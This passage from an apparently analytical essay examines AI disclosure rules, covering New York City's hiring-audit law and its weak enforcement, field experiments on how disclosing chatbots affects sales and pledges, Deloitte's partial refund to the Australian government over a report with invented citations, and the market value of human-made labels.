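Employers with good audit results may be the ones that publish them. Audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the researchers collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the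 market would fall below that level. The published ratios could also be high because the tools performed well, but the researchers thought it unlikely that almost all of them did.

A later, wider search found more audits but not many more employers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% use software to manage applications. This comparison exaggerates the gap because some of that software doesn't score anyone and some of the companies may not hire in the city. Gerchick and colleagues also found that employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

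New York City hasn't checked employers' claims very thoroughly. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

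Complaints are a poor way to enforce a disclosure law, because an applicant who never gets a notice has no reason to complain. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could help test an employer's claim that managers, not the software, make the decisions.

The word "primarily" in California's SB 947 similarly lets employers argue about which decisions the law covers. Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A rule that covered any use of software in a decision would close the gap left by "primarily", but it would also require notices for decisions the software barely affected.

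None of this work shows that the New York City law changed whom employers hired or how many people they employed, because the researchers counted audits and notices, not hires. *Null Compliance* concludes that too few employers have published anything to tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect on it. The New York City Council (2026) has since passed a law ordering a study of how such tools affect employees.

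### What customers do when they are told

The best-known evidence that disclosure reduces sales comes from an experiment that predates today's AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes a company's sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, each randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. A disclosed chatbot would therefore sell roughly as much as an inexperienced worker, so a company that had to disclose could still save on wages but would lose the extra sales.

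A larger experiment found a much smaller loss. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), the Chinese freight platform YunYou had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosing the chatbot at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The drivers may have been more patient than Luo's customers because the calls were about loads they could be paid to carry.

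Making the chatbot sound more human offset the loss. When the researchers added interjections and filler words, drivers were 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to show interest in taking the order. These additions still improved results when the chatbot disclosed what it was. A firm can therefore comply with the rule and win back the business through the chatbot's design. A policy brief from Universidade Católica Portuguesa (2025) similarly advises companies to disclose early and use emojis, humour and personalisation. However, someone who misses the disclosure at the start of a call may be more easily fooled by a chatbot that hesitates like a person.

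Xu and colleagues published their experiment in a 2026 journal issue, but they had already described it in a working paper, *Chatbots in Logistics* (2022). Neither field experiment therefore shows how customers respond to the far more fluent voice agents of 2026. More recently, Grabe and Lübke registered a plan in *Justification for AI Use* (2025) to test whether an extra sentence explaining the AI's role keeps callers from hanging up. That trial may show how best to word a disclosure, but not how many callers hang up because of the disclosure itself.

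The strongest recent evidence about real spending comes from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where people pledge money to proposed projects. Since August 2023, Kickstarter has required creators to describe how they use AI. Wang and Liang (*How to Disclose?*, 2026) compared projects that used AI with other projects before and after the rule. They estimate that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. If both figures apply to a typical campaign, the average pledge per backer also fell by about a fifth.

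Wang and Liang identified AI projects by keyword search. Because the study wasn't randomised, their estimate assumes that nothing else changed for AI projects at the same time. Public opinion of AI was shifting quickly in 2023, so some of the fall may have happened without the rule. But backers were deciding how to spend their own money, so the result is more relevant to clients than a survey rating would be.

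Projects lost more if they used AI heavily or if the disclosure had a very upbeat tone, and less if the creator described the use in detail and in a way that seemed authentic. Wang and Liang then ran four online experiments with edited versions of real Kickstarter disclosures. Detailed disclosures made creators seem more competent and reduced the suspicion that they were making misleading claims about AI, while excessive cheerfulness increased that suspicion. A creator who must disclose AI use would therefore do better to write "AI drew the background textures and I painted the characters" than to express excitement about AI.

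In other settings, labels seem to change little. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that public policy messages labelled as written by an expert AI model were nearly as persuasive as those labelled as written by a human expert or left unlabelled. People can be persuaded by an argument whoever wrote it, but a backer who pledges money to an artist is also relying on that artist's ability.

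A label also can't change much if the customer already knows. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 98% of the people who saw no label still recognised that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did make it less persuasive. About 30% of the people who saw no AI label said they had seen one, so a company or regulator that surveys customers about whether they noticed a disclosure could greatly overestimate how many did.

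Disclosure still seems to cost firms money when buyers care who did the work and wouldn't otherwise have known. The cost to a company with a modern voice agent is uncertain. The 79.7% figure is a poor guide to it because customers in 2019 had little experience of capable AI and may have taken a chatbot's call as a sign of bad service.

### What the Australian government got back

Clients can also respond after the fact. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations received a refund from Deloitte over a welfare review it had commissioned in December 2024, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

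The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations acted after outsiders had found the errors in Deloitte's report. Correspondence released by the department shows that, after a media enquiry about an academic's concerns, a deputy secretary emailed Deloitte, calling the allegations "serious" and asking for a response by the end of the day. The Australian Financial Review reported the suspected AI use on 22 August 2025. Three days later, the Department of Finance spoke to Deloitte, and it followed up in writing about the accuracy of the report's information and footnotes. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) formally apologised in a letter to the employment department's secretary.

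Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. That is about 22% of the contract's value, so Deloitte kept about A$343,000 for a report that had needed correcting. The department maintained that the report's substance stood, which may explain why it didn't ask for more. The department also avoided a dispute over how much an invented footnote should reduce the fee for a 237-page report.

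A refund of that size gives a consulting firm only a weak reason to check its work. Suppose the firm expects a 5% chance that a client will discover invented sources in a report. The expected refund is about A$4,850, which would pay for roughly 24 hours of checking at A$200 an hour. If the contract required a full refund, the expected loss would be A$22,000 and the firm could justify 110 hours. Damage to the firm's reputation would add to both losses, and for a firm as well known as Deloitte it was probably larger than the refund.

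Public buyers have to write their own contract terms on AI use, because even the EU's rules don't require consultants to label private advice. Under a clause that only required disclosure, Deloitte would have had to tell the department that hired it which AI tool it used, but the department already held the licence for that tool. A fixed financial penalty for each invented source would be more useful, because a client could enforce it by checking the footnotes, without proving that AI was responsible. It would also apply to human consultants who made up references, which seems fair.

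### Labels for work made by people

If buyers value AI work less, sellers who don't use AI have a reason to advertise that. Similarly, in several of the notices that the Cornell students found, New York City employers told applicants that they did not use automated hiring tools, or did not rely on them alone.

Kim and colleagues found that people paid less to workers who had used AI, but experiments on this AI penalty don't show what a human-made label is worth. That depends on what buyers assume about unlabelled work. Suppose a buyer would pay $120 for an illustration drawn by a person and $80 for one made with AI. If she thinks half of all unlabelled illustrations involve AI, she will pay $100 for an unlabelled one, and a label she trusts would add $20. If she thinks nearly all unlabelled illustrations are human work, the label adds almost nothing. A credible human-made label should therefore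 be worth more as AI use grows.

Many buyers may not believe the label, though. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 44% of managers rejected a truthful denial. If the same share of buyers disbelieved the label and offered $80 while the rest offered $120, the average offer would be about $102, and the label would add about $2 instead of $20.

Even the Kickstarter result doesn't show whether human creators gained, because Wang and Liang measured how AI projects did relative to others on the same site. Some backers may have moved their money from AI projects to projects made by hand, in which case part of the 39.8% would be a gain for human creators. Others may have kept their money. A platform could test for a gain by giving some sellers a verified human-made label at random and comparing their prices with those of similar sellers without one.
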